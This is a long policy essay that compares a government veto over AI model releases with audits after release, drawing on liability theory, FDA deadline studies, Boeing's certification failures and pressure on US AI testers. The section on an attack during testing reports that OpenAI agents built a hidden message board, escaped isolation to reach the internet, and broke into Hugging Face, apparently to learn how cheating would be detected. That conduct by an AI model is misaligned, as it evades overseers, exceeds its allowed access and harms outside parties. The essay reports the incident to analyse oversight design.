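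Fable's European users lost access because of a decision in Washington, seven weeks before the Commission's powers began. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it disappeared. The Commission can restrict a model only on the European market, while the American order affected users everywhere because Anthropic is based in the United States.

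### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release. Its influence comes from its technical staff and from companies wanting its help. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes it as far larger and more powerful than CAISI, which the article calls a "bit player".

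The institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and nobody else had by the end of June. Amazon's much narrower technique emerged within days of the launch. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so this one did not exactly mean the tests had failed, but they had not addressed the question that concerned officials on 12 June. Neither government had said in advance which kind of jailbreak would be serious enough to stop a release.

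Testing by agreement also works only if the developer is free to share its model. If the unpublished US framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, as Conner thinks possible, the British institute could, through no decision of Britain's, lose early access to American models.

China comes closest to a government veto. Since 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. Loesel argues that regulators turned this into a licensing system by withholding registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". He works for the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, and uses China as a warning against government review in the United States, so he has a reason to describe it starkly. But if a service cannot open without registration, officials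 can block it by refusing to register it.

The Chinese rules apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Regulators can refuse a chatbot because it helps people build weapons or because it gives politically unacceptable answers, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applied. Loesel fears that safety and politics could become mixed in the United States too, with an administration first asking for protection against cyberattacks and later asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. There is no sign of this yet, since the conditions that Lutnick set for Fable concerned only security. A published list of permitted grounds for intervention would make such a change easier to notice.

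### Was the American review voluntary?

A government without a formal veto can stop a release, at least when the developer is American and hosts the model itself. Lutnick did so with an old law and the threat of prosecution. The White House then got a more limited version of the same result by request. One person familiar with the Fable episode predicted this to Axios, calling it "a de-facto licensing regime".

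The informal approach was fast. Officials heard about the jailbreak on a Thursday, and Fable was offline on Friday night. That speed would have been very valuable if the jailbreak had allowed strangers to attack banks or hospitals. A statutory process with hearings could have taken longer than the nineteen days that Fable was unavailable.

But the speed depended on Jassy raising the subject on a call about something else. The government had known about the launch, had helped test the safeguards, and had not objected. Somebody outside the government then found a problem and told the right official. A process that relies on tips from outsiders will miss dangerous models whose flaws nobody reports, and it lets companies make trouble for their competitors. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress also warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

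The lack of written rules made it harder for Anthropic to respond to the government's objections than it was for the supporters of the Messina bridge to respond to Italy's Court of Audit. The court put its objections in writing, so the Italian government could work through the missing opinions and cost figures. Anthropic received a letter without reasons, heard the evidence only verbally and had to work out for itself what would satisfy officials. Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice", whereas a stay on a disputed federal contract is normally limited to 100 days. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This is notable from a company whose product the government had just blocked, although a company that expects controls anyway has good reason to prefer predictable ones.

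Other developers also learned little from the episode. They know that a Mythos-level model attracts attention, but not how the NSA measures that level, which jailbreaks are serious or how long a delay might last. Anthropic has started drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could have shortened the argument over Fable, but only if officials had agreed beforehand to use it. The September Accord did not end the uncertainty. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the accord's flexibility but complained that companies cannot tell when, how or on what grounds the government may step in.

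## When is stopping a release better than correcting it afterwards?

Before a government could tell AI companies when it would intervene, it would have to work out when intervening does more good than harm. Economists have studied this question since at least the 1980s, mostly for dangerous products, drugs and company mergers. Checking beforehand takes time and blocks some good products and mergers by mistake. Waiting allows damage to happen before somebody notices and acts. The choice depends heavily on whether anyone can undo that damage, or at least pay for it.

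### Making the company pay afterwards

Economists usually compare advance approval with liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, rather than with audits. Liability applies after an accident, but it also affects what a company does beforehand. Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the right amount of safety spending, because an extra dollar spent on safety saves the company as much as it saves everyone else. The court only has to measure the harm, not decide how the company should have built its product.

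Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. This argument is weaker when the developer doesn't understand the danger either. In the earlier invented case, Larkfield believed its file on Heron was accurate.

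The case for stopping a release is stronger when the developer could not pay for the damage its model might cause. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and its model could cause $1 billion of damage. A $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%, which saves society $10 million on average, so it is worth buying. But the company can never pay more than $100 million, so the safeguard saves it only $1 million on average and it has no financial reason to buy it. The largest AI developers could pay much more than $100 million, but a small company or university group publishing a model's weights could not, and some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for.

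Victims may also have trouble suing. A hospital hit by a cyberattack often can't tell which AI model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. A retrospective audit could make liability more effective by publishing evidence that victims could not collect themselves.

As for running costs, courts work only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone, though frontier releases are few.

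Shavell thought society was broadly sensible to leave typical accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate many serious hazards to health and the environment directly. By that standard, bad tax advice from a chatbot is a matter for the courts, while a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs checks before release. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that using both liability and regulation is generally better, because regulators lack information and some companies escape paying for the harm they cause, so neither tool gets the level of risk right by itself.

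The usual liability rule also gives companies too little reason to limit how often they release models. A company pays only if it was negligent, meaning it took less care than a court thinks it should have. A careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it engages in the risky activity too often, as Shavell's later survey explains. Strict liability fixes this by making the company pay even if it was careful, but the law reserves it mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

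### When only use reveals the danger

An AI overseer might not learn enough about a model until people have used it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study an extreme version of this problem in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. In the first period, a regulator either blocks an activity, in which case nobody learns anything about it, or allows it, and everyone finds out how good or bad it is. After allowing it, the regulator can let it continue into a second period or order the company to undo it, which has a cost.

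In an invented example, a product has a 70% chance of being good, which brings society a gain of 10 in the first period, and a 30% chance of being bad, which brings a loss of 30. If the regulator allows the product, society loses 2 on average in that period. The regulator then removes a bad product and keeps a good one. The second period lasts five times as long, so a good product brings another 50, which adds 35 on average. The expected total is 33 minus 30% of the cost of removal.

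That total is positive as long as removal costs less than 110, so the regulator should allow a product that it expects to be harmful, because the chance of discovering that it is good is worth the risk. If removal costs more than 110, the regulator should block the product. If it costs more than 150, the regulator would leave even a proven bad product on the market, because removal would cost more than the damage still to come.

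Ottaviani and Wickelgren's general result is that, if the company would go ahead anyway, the regulator should block an activity in advance only when it is harmful on average and expensive enough to undo.

Publishing model weights is effectively impossible to undo, but in this theory that isn't enough to justify a veto. The regulator should still allow a release that is good on average, because the theory assumes the regulator can learn only by allowing it. An overseer of AI releases can also learn by testing the model or watching a hosted version before the weights are published, so delaying a promising but irreversible release may be worthwhile.

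A shorter second period also favors blocking a release, because it leaves less time to benefit from what the regulator has learned. In the invented example, if the second period were only as long as the first, the regulator should block the product once removal cost more than about 17, instead of 110. Developers often replace AI models within months, which strengthens the case for checking them beforehand. However, an auditor may learn something from one model that helps with the next, and the theory does not count this benefit.

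The power to undo things later also changes how companies behave, in ways that could help or hurt:

- A company may abandon a useful product because it fears having to withdraw it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that this can happen only if the company expects to gain less from the product than society does. The regulator could compensate it for a withdrawal, or promise not to review the product again.
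- A company may behave better after launch to avoid an order to withdraw. This works when the products that are best for society are also the most profitable.
- A company may deliberately make its product harder to remove. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which began to combine its systems with WhatsApp's after buying it, making a later break-up more expensive.

An AI developer could make withdrawal useless by building its model deeply into customers' systems or by publishing the weights early. The threat of withdrawal could encourage developers to do this, and only a check before release would prevent it.

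### Testing first and watching afterwards

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models learning about a product both before and after its release. Testing before release costs money but exposes nobody to the product. After release, information arrives without further testing costs, but a bad product does harm while it stays on the market. The ideal regulator keeps updating its estimate of the chance that the product is good and acts when the estimate crosses one of three thresholds.

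In an invented example, the regulator might abandon a product if the chance falls to 30%, approve it if the chance reaches 80%, and withdraw it if the chance later falls to 50%. A product at 60% would therefore stay on the market if already approved, but would need more testing if not. The regulator can be stricter before release because it can still learn more without exposing the public.

In practice the company pays for the tests and decides when to give up, and its interests differ from society's. It does not bear all the harm its product might cause and may not receive all the benefits. If the benefits to other people are large, the company gives up on testing too early. The regulator should then approve products more easily, and withdraw them less readily, than it ideally would, so that the company has more reason to continue testing. Henry and colleagues therefore conclude that authorisation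 should be lenient wherever governments use it.

That conclusion depends on what other powers the government has. If benefits to others are small, the company is too eager to release, and the best policy combines the ideal standards with liability. But if the government can only approve and withdraw models, the same analysis calls for stricter standards than the ideal. The argument for lenient approval is therefore weaker where victims can't sue or the developer can't pay, which may well be the case for the worst harms from AI. The largest developers also seem unlikely to need easier approval to keep building models, though a small company working on medical AI might.

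Henry and colleagues would let approval protect a company from lawsuits only when the benefits to others are large. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, defend such protection because courts make mistakes, and companies that cannot predict them may avoid useful work. In 2008 the US Supreme Court protected the maker of a government-approved medical device from lawsuits, but in 2009 it let patients sue over an approved drug. A law that gave AI developers no protection for having an overseer's consent, as suggested earlier, would keep responsibility clear, but it might discourage some useful releases.

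The main version of Henry and colleagues' theory assumes that harm accrues steadily and stops, at no cost, when the company withdraws the product. This is a fair approximation for a hosted chatbot that gives some users bad advice, but a poor one for weights that people have already downloaded or for a single attack that does most of its damage in a day. In the latter two cases, the regulator gains much less from being able to reverse its approval, so more depends on getting the approval right.

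### An invented example with numbers

We can use a simple calculation to compare a veto with an audit when some harm is immediate. The numbers here are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

A new AI model is dangerous with probability p. If the developer releases a dangerous model, it does damage K at once and then h each week for D weeks, until an audit finds the problem and the developer withdraws the model. A safe model is worth b a week to its users for L weeks.

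A veto-holder reviews the model first, which delays it by T weeks. It catches a dangerous model with probability q and wrongly blocks a safe one with probability f. The veto is better than the audit when:

**p × q × (hD + K) > (1 − p) × b × (T + fL)**

Stopping a release is better than correcting it afterwards when the harm the veto prevents, on average, is greater than what users of safe models lose from delays and wrongly blocked releases.

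Suppose 2% of models are dangerous and the overseer catches 60% of them. A dangerous model costs 20 a week for 10 weeks, and a safe one is worth 10 a week for 26 weeks. Review takes four weeks and wrongly blocks 5% of safe models. The veto is then better if K is above about 4,130, which equals the value of a safe model to its users over almost eight years.

The number is high because the overseer stops a dangerous model only about once in 83 releases. For each one it stops, it reviews about 82 safe models. Each safe model loses 53 on average, 40 from the wait and 13 from the risk of a wrong refusal, and the benefit of stopping one dangerous model has to make up for the losses on all 82.

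The table shows how the break-even value of K moves when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Break-even K, roughly |
|---|---|
| None | 4,130 |
| Review takes 100 days, the normal limit for a US contract dispute | 12,530 |
| Review takes one week | 1,680 |
| Review adds no delay at all | 860 |
| The overseer never blocks a safe model | 3,070 |
| The overseer catches 90% of dangerous models | 2,690 |
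| An audit takes 100 weeks to find the danger | 2,330 |
| One model in 10 is dangerous | 600 |
| One model in 500 is dangerous | 43,880 |

Each extra week of review raises the break-even K by about 820, so making the review three weeks shorter helps more than catching many more of the dangerous models. If K were 10,000, the overseer could take up to about eleven weeks and still do more good than harm. If K were 1,000, it could take only about one day.

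T includes only the delay the review adds, so an overseer could shorten it by testing while the developer prepares the launch. But the developer might then change the version being tested, which was the problem with Heron.

Permanent harm can justify a veto even if little happens on the first day. In the example, if nobody can withdraw the model and it keeps causing 20 in harm a week, the veto becomes the better choice after a little over four years with K at zero. Even a fast audit helps in that case only if somebody can act on its findings. So a veto over publishing weights is easier to justify than one over a hosted model with the same abilities. People also lose less from a veto over the weights if they can use the hosted version during the review, because they give up only the additional benefit of having the weights.

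The share of frontier models dangerous enough to matter is the most important number in the table and the least certain. Nobody knows whether it is closer to one in ten or one in five hundred, and the case for a veto depends heavily on the answer. K is also hard to estimate. If 99 dangerous models in 100 did almost no immediate damage and the last one did 500,000, the average would be 5,000, enough to justify the veto in the first row. Records of ordinary incidents would probably not include that one case, so a regulator relying on them would conclude that it did not need a veto.

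### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a refused model is never released. In practice a developer can often repair a dangerous model or answer a mistaken objection, as Larkfield did when it added safeguards and launched three weeks late. Wrong refusals are therefore likely to do less harm than the example suggests. A developer that expects a review may also test its models more carefully, which would prevent harm even if the overseer never refused a release.

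However, blocking one model prevents less harm if a similar one is already available, as Anthropic argued about Fable. K in the formula should be only the extra damage from this release, which may be much less than all the damage people could do with the model. A developer's competitors are usually close behind, so this is a serious objection to a veto that covers only some companies.

The example also treats each model as either safe or dangerous, but the same abilities can make a model both. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers and defenders, and a four-week delay keeps it from both. A limited preview for security firms would give defenders a head start, but no single value of b can describe such a release.

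q and f would not stay fixed either, because fear of blame affects how real reviewers decide. The formula also counts only harm that begins at release, but an AI model can cause harm before then.

### An attack during testing

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company trained several research models in May and June 2026 that it did not plan to release publicly. It ran many AI agents, each a copy of a model working on a task, and meant to keep most of them isolated from one another and from the internet. But some agents found they could leave messages for others on an internal server that stored software, and use the same server to get online.

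An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the people leading this response did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another one.

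In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to break into software. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) describes the investigation in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

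The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to find out how the scoring system might detect cheating. OpenAI's version of that system did not check for cheating, so the attack would not have improved the agents' scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the following day.

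A veto over public release would not have prevented the attack, because the model that led it was for internal use only, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. On 8 July, as the White House was lifting its limits on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's agents were regaining internet access from inside a test.

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, when its staff had a warning, but they misjudged what was happening and decided to let it continue. An independent overseer might have been more cautious, since it would have had less interest in finishing the tests. But within two weeks it would have needed to see the alert, understand it and reach somebody who could halt the run.

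The tests may also have been riskier than a normal launch. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, which is a reasonable way to measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. A veto-holder that demands more tests of this kind before each release could therefore increase the danger if the developer doesn't contain them properly.

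### METR's case for looking earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it. METR thinks tests before release are probably necessary, but not enough.

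A veto could even lengthen the time a model spends inside the company before release. If Larkfield's staff use Heron during an overseer's four-week review, somebody could steal it during those four extra weeks. Stopping internal use during the review would reduce the risk of misuse, but METR points out that theft remains possible as long as the weights exist.

In the earlier example, if half of K came before the release, the veto could prevent only the other half, so K would have to be about 8,260 instead of 4,130 for the veto to be worthwhile. A veto at release is still useful against harm that comes from public access, such as a criminal asking a chatbot for help with an attack, but it is much less useful against theft or an agent that escapes from a test.

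A safety check before internal use can still come too late. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and wants developers to secure a model's weights before they build a more powerful one. OpenAI has introduced a safety review before staff use a model. But its agents first left messages for each other on 12 May, during training, before such a review would have taken place. They attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which the review might itself have required.

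This leaves the conditions in which a company trains and tests its models, such as how well it isolates them, who watches them and who can stop a run. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strict security long before anyone uses the results. An overseer could inspect these conditions regularly, with no release to approve or refuse. It could also require developers to report serious alerts. Under such a rule, someone outside OpenAI would have learned of the 27 June warning two weeks before the attack.

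## How does a veto change the overseer's incentives and the pressure on it?

The calculation above kept the overseer's accuracy fixed, but deadlines, fear of blame and the risk of losing their jobs affect how strict real reviewers are. Most of the evidence comes from the American agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, and some comes from the US government's AI testing centre, which has had three leaders since April 2026.

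### Who notices a needless delay?

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug in the United States. If the FDA approves a drug that injures people, the victims can sue and Congress can hold hearings. If the FDA takes an extra year to approve a good drug, some patients who could have lived die, but their families rarely know that the delay was the reason. Reviewers who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to wait.

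In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so silence counted as consent, as it now does in Italy's contract checks. Kelsey kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Congress changed the law that year so that companies had to wait for approval. Kelsey was right to delay, but if thalidomide had been harmless, she would have faced little beyond the company's complaints.

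The harm from delay doesn't always stay hidden, though. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) note in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA's critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained about slow approvals, not refusals. AIDS patients had the most urgent complaint, because they knew which drugs they were waiting for and that they might not live to get them. A speaker in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* recalls that the agency did not realise it was "protecting people to death" until HIV patients alerted it.

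People would probably notice a delayed AI model much sooner than a delayed drug. The developer knows what each week of delay costs and can tell reporters, and its customers are already using the previous version. OpenAI's thirteen-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 made national news. But harm from an approved model can be hard to trace.

An AI overseer with a veto may therefore be too lenient about ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, and too cautious about hacking or biological weapons, where a single disaster could end the careers of everyone who signed the approval. This is a guess, because no Western AI overseer has held a formal veto long enough to show a pattern. The American government's handling of Fable fits this guess fairly well. Officials raised no objection before the launch, but demanded a shutdown about a day after hearing of a specific jailbreak.

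### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Governments often use deadlines to speed up cautious reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect substantial fees from drug companies, and in return the FDA agreed to time limits. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, and fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

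A deadline makes it much easier to punish an agency for being slow. Carpenter and co-authors (2012) argue that anyone can see when an agency has missed a deadline, and that a cut to its budget is a quick and certain penalty. The damage from a rushed decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A reviewer with a deadline may therefore have more to fear from missing it than from making a bad decision.

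Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already looked for evidence of this in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2005, they compared those approved shortly before the deadline with the rest. They found that 14% of the deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of the others.

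The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data only 88 of 314 drugs fell into that group, so the two sides probably dated approvals or deadlines differently.

In July 2008 Carpenter published revised figures. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had "missed a whole bunch". The new rates were 15% of the 88 deadline drugs and 5% of the other 226, which reduced the gap from nearly five to one to three to one. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change the result a lot.

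The 2012 study covered a longer period and more kinds of problems, including safety alerts. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more problems later. Carpenter and his co-authors also looked at meetings of the FDA's advisory committees. They suggest that the rush does the most damage at the end of a review, when the FDA should be working out what the label must warn about and how doctors should manage the risks.

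The FDA's side replied again in *Time Enough for Safety*, where Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of them an FDA economist, wrote that the study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. With their own cleaned data, they found the link between time limits and later safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Neither side was neutral, since Carpenter was defending his own finding and the FDA its own record. Deadlines may also not be the cause of the pattern, because a drug that raises difficult questions is likely to take all the time available and might cause more trouble later under any timetable. The evidence makes it plausible that deadlines lead to worse approvals, but doesn't settle how much worse. Carpenter and his co-authors also accept that getting drugs to patients sooner could outweigh the harm.

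Suppose that, in the invented example from the last section, a deadline cuts the AI overseer's review from four weeks to two. The break-even value of the damage, K, stays at about 4,130 if the share of dangerous models the overseer catches falls from 60% to about 37%. If K is 10,000, the shorter review does more harm than good once that share drops below about 50%. So a rushed review can still be worthwhile, but less so as the possible damage grows.

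Hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. The amount of funding affected review times much more than whether it came from fees. This is only partly reassuring about industry fees, because the study measured how fast reviewers worked, not how lenient they were. The FDA also collects fees from many companies, whereas an AI overseer might collect them from half a dozen and could hardly ignore one that threatened to lobby against renewing the fees.

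### When Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

An overseer can depend on a developer for knowledge as well as money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it, so it has a veto. But it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. People on Boeing's payroll do this work on Boeing aircraft.

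A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in the aircraft's development. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In the invented example, Larkfield made a mistake similar to Boeing's when it changed Heron after testing it.

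In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee published its investigation, which described a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did the FAA's checking. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing made the decisions about their careers.

The FAA could legally have refused to certify the aircraft, but that power was of little use because the officials who held it did not understand the danger.

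There are serious arguments for delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft much better than any government inspector could, and US airlines had no major fatal crash between 2009 and 2025 while relying heavily on this system. Congress kept delegation after the two disasters, but in December 2020 it gave the FAA more control over which employees do the checking and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with them.

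AI evaluators depend on developers at least as much, and they have no veto. The largest AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A bill drafted by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to have a licensed private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have some of the same worries as Boeing's employees. A regulator that can take away auditors' licences would at least give them a reason not to be too lenient.

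### Why the FAA does not investigate crashes

After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the European Union a day later. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash.

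The FAA said it was waiting for evidence that linked the two crashes, which is a respectable reason. But grounding the MAX also meant admitting that its own approval had been a mistake, a conflict that auditors call a self-review threat. Regulators abroad had also accepted the aircraft, but they had relied heavily on the FAA's work and had less to defend. Outsiders can't tell how much this conflict affected the FAA's decision, and an agency's own staff may not know either.

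The United States deals with part of the problem by having a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate aviation accidents, including any part the FAA's decisions played. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. A 1974 act moved it out because investigators might have to criticise the department's own agencies. The NTSB publishes findings and makes recommendations, to which the department must reply within 90 days, but it can't issue certificates, ground aircraft or impose fines.

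An independent investigator is useful only if someone acts on its advice. In June 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew out over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. Within weeks, the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA could have ordered the changes but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew out near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

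The NTSB found the DC-10's fault in time, but the FAA, which had approved the plane, did too little about it. Separating investigation from approval produced an honest diagnosis in 1972 but left the decision with the FAA. A body that investigates AI incidents could have the same problem if its recommendations go to the agency that approved the model. One remedy is to send them to a third party, such as a legislature, as US inspectors general do.

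AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR, one of the two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, also tests models for OpenAI before release and needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access to the next one. But it has no power to approve releases, so it had no decision of its own to defend. If METR had held a veto, someone else would have had to do at least part of the investigation.

### What developers would tell a veto-holder

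A veto gives an overseer a strong way to get information, because the applicant can't go ahead until the overseer is satisfied. Kelsey used this power when she kept asking for more data on thalidomide. A retrospective auditor with a legal right to records can demand them too, but by then the product is on sale and the company may lose nothing by answering slowly.

However, a veto also gives the applicant more to lose by answering honestly. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. They had concealed how MCAS really worked, so the documents the FAA received left out the information it most needed. A simulator training requirement would have made the MAX harder to sell, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the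 FAA imposed one.

The FAA faced this problem with pilots' mistakes. In 1975 it set up a confidential scheme for reporting safety problems, and a year later it handed the scheme to NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally agrees not to punish a pilot who reports an accidental violation, and NASA has received well over a million reports. A veto-holder for AI could likewise learn more about near misses if developers' staff could report them to somebody else.

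Neither Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) nor CAISI, the American testing unit, can block a release. According to Transformer, the published safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which probably explains most of the difference. AISI's findings show that an overseer can learn a great deal without a veto if developers cooperate and its staff are good enough.

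Developers may become more guarded as testing becomes more closely tied to the power to block a release. AI analysts thought companies might change their release plans if they worried that national-security officials would consider a model risky and slow it down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Nobody has published evidence that any company has withheld test results for this reason, and such evidence would be hard to find. A veto seems much better at getting information the overseer already knows to ask for than at getting people to volunteer a problem.

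### How the White House silenced its testers

CAISI has had a very difficult year even though it never had a veto and no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to follow its advice. Its experience therefore can't show how a veto would affect an overseer politically.

- **April 2026:** The White House made CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, resign after four days. He had previously worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, and the Washington Post reported that the White House acted when it realised this, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.
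- **May:** The Commerce Department announced on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Within a week it had deleted the details from its website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found.
- **June:** Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Its internal testing continued.
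- **July:** Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The administration did not give a reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been its acting director since then.
- **November:** Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

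Some of this has a harmless explanation. Many governments would worry about a director who had just left one of the companies he was supposed to test. The halt on publication began as a pause while agencies carried out the June executive order, though it had not ended by November. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs because its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The former officials spoke anonymously, so nobody can check their account of the new reporting line.

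The more worrying explanation is that politicians wanted control over findings that could embarrass them or the companies. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or tone down its results to please the AI industry. Surprisingly, parts of the industry supported the centre, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources. A company may well prefer dealing with a small civilian office that can't block releases to dealing with security officials who might try to.

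The halt on publication came about a week after Trump signed the June order, which brought security officials into the testing of new models. Hindustan Times reported that some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. So the government's growing interest in controlling releases may have increased the pressure on its testers, even though the testers had no control over releases. Burns was fired before the order, so the order can't explain all of the pressure.

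Overseers without a veto can lose their jobs as abruptly as those with one, even when a law protects them. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who have no veto, most by a short email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued.

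In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. But she declined to put the eight back in their jobs because the President could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. So the law could delay a dismissal by a month and force the President to give reasons, which might have embarrassed him, but it couldn't stop him if he was determined to remove someone.

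Governments in Ontario and Italy turned on their auditors partly in reaction to a veto, but the cases of the American inspectors general suggest that the power to investigate and publish critical reports can be enough to provoke a government.

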